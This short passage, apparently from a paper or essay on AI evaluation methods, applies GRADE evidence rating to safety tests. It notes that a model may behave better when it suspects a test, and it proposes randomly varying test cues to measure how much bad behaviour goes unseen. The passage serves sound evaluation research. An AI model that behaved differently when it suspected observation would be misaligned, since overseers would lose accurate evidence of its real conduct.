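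Under GRADE, a rater would treat this as indirectness, because behaviour under suspicion is a proxy for behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers could reduce the problem by randomly varying the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. If bad behaviour stayed equally rare when there were few clues and the model showed much less suspicion, a rater would have a good reason not to rate down the evidence. If bad behaviour became more common, the difference would show how much of it the original test had missed.
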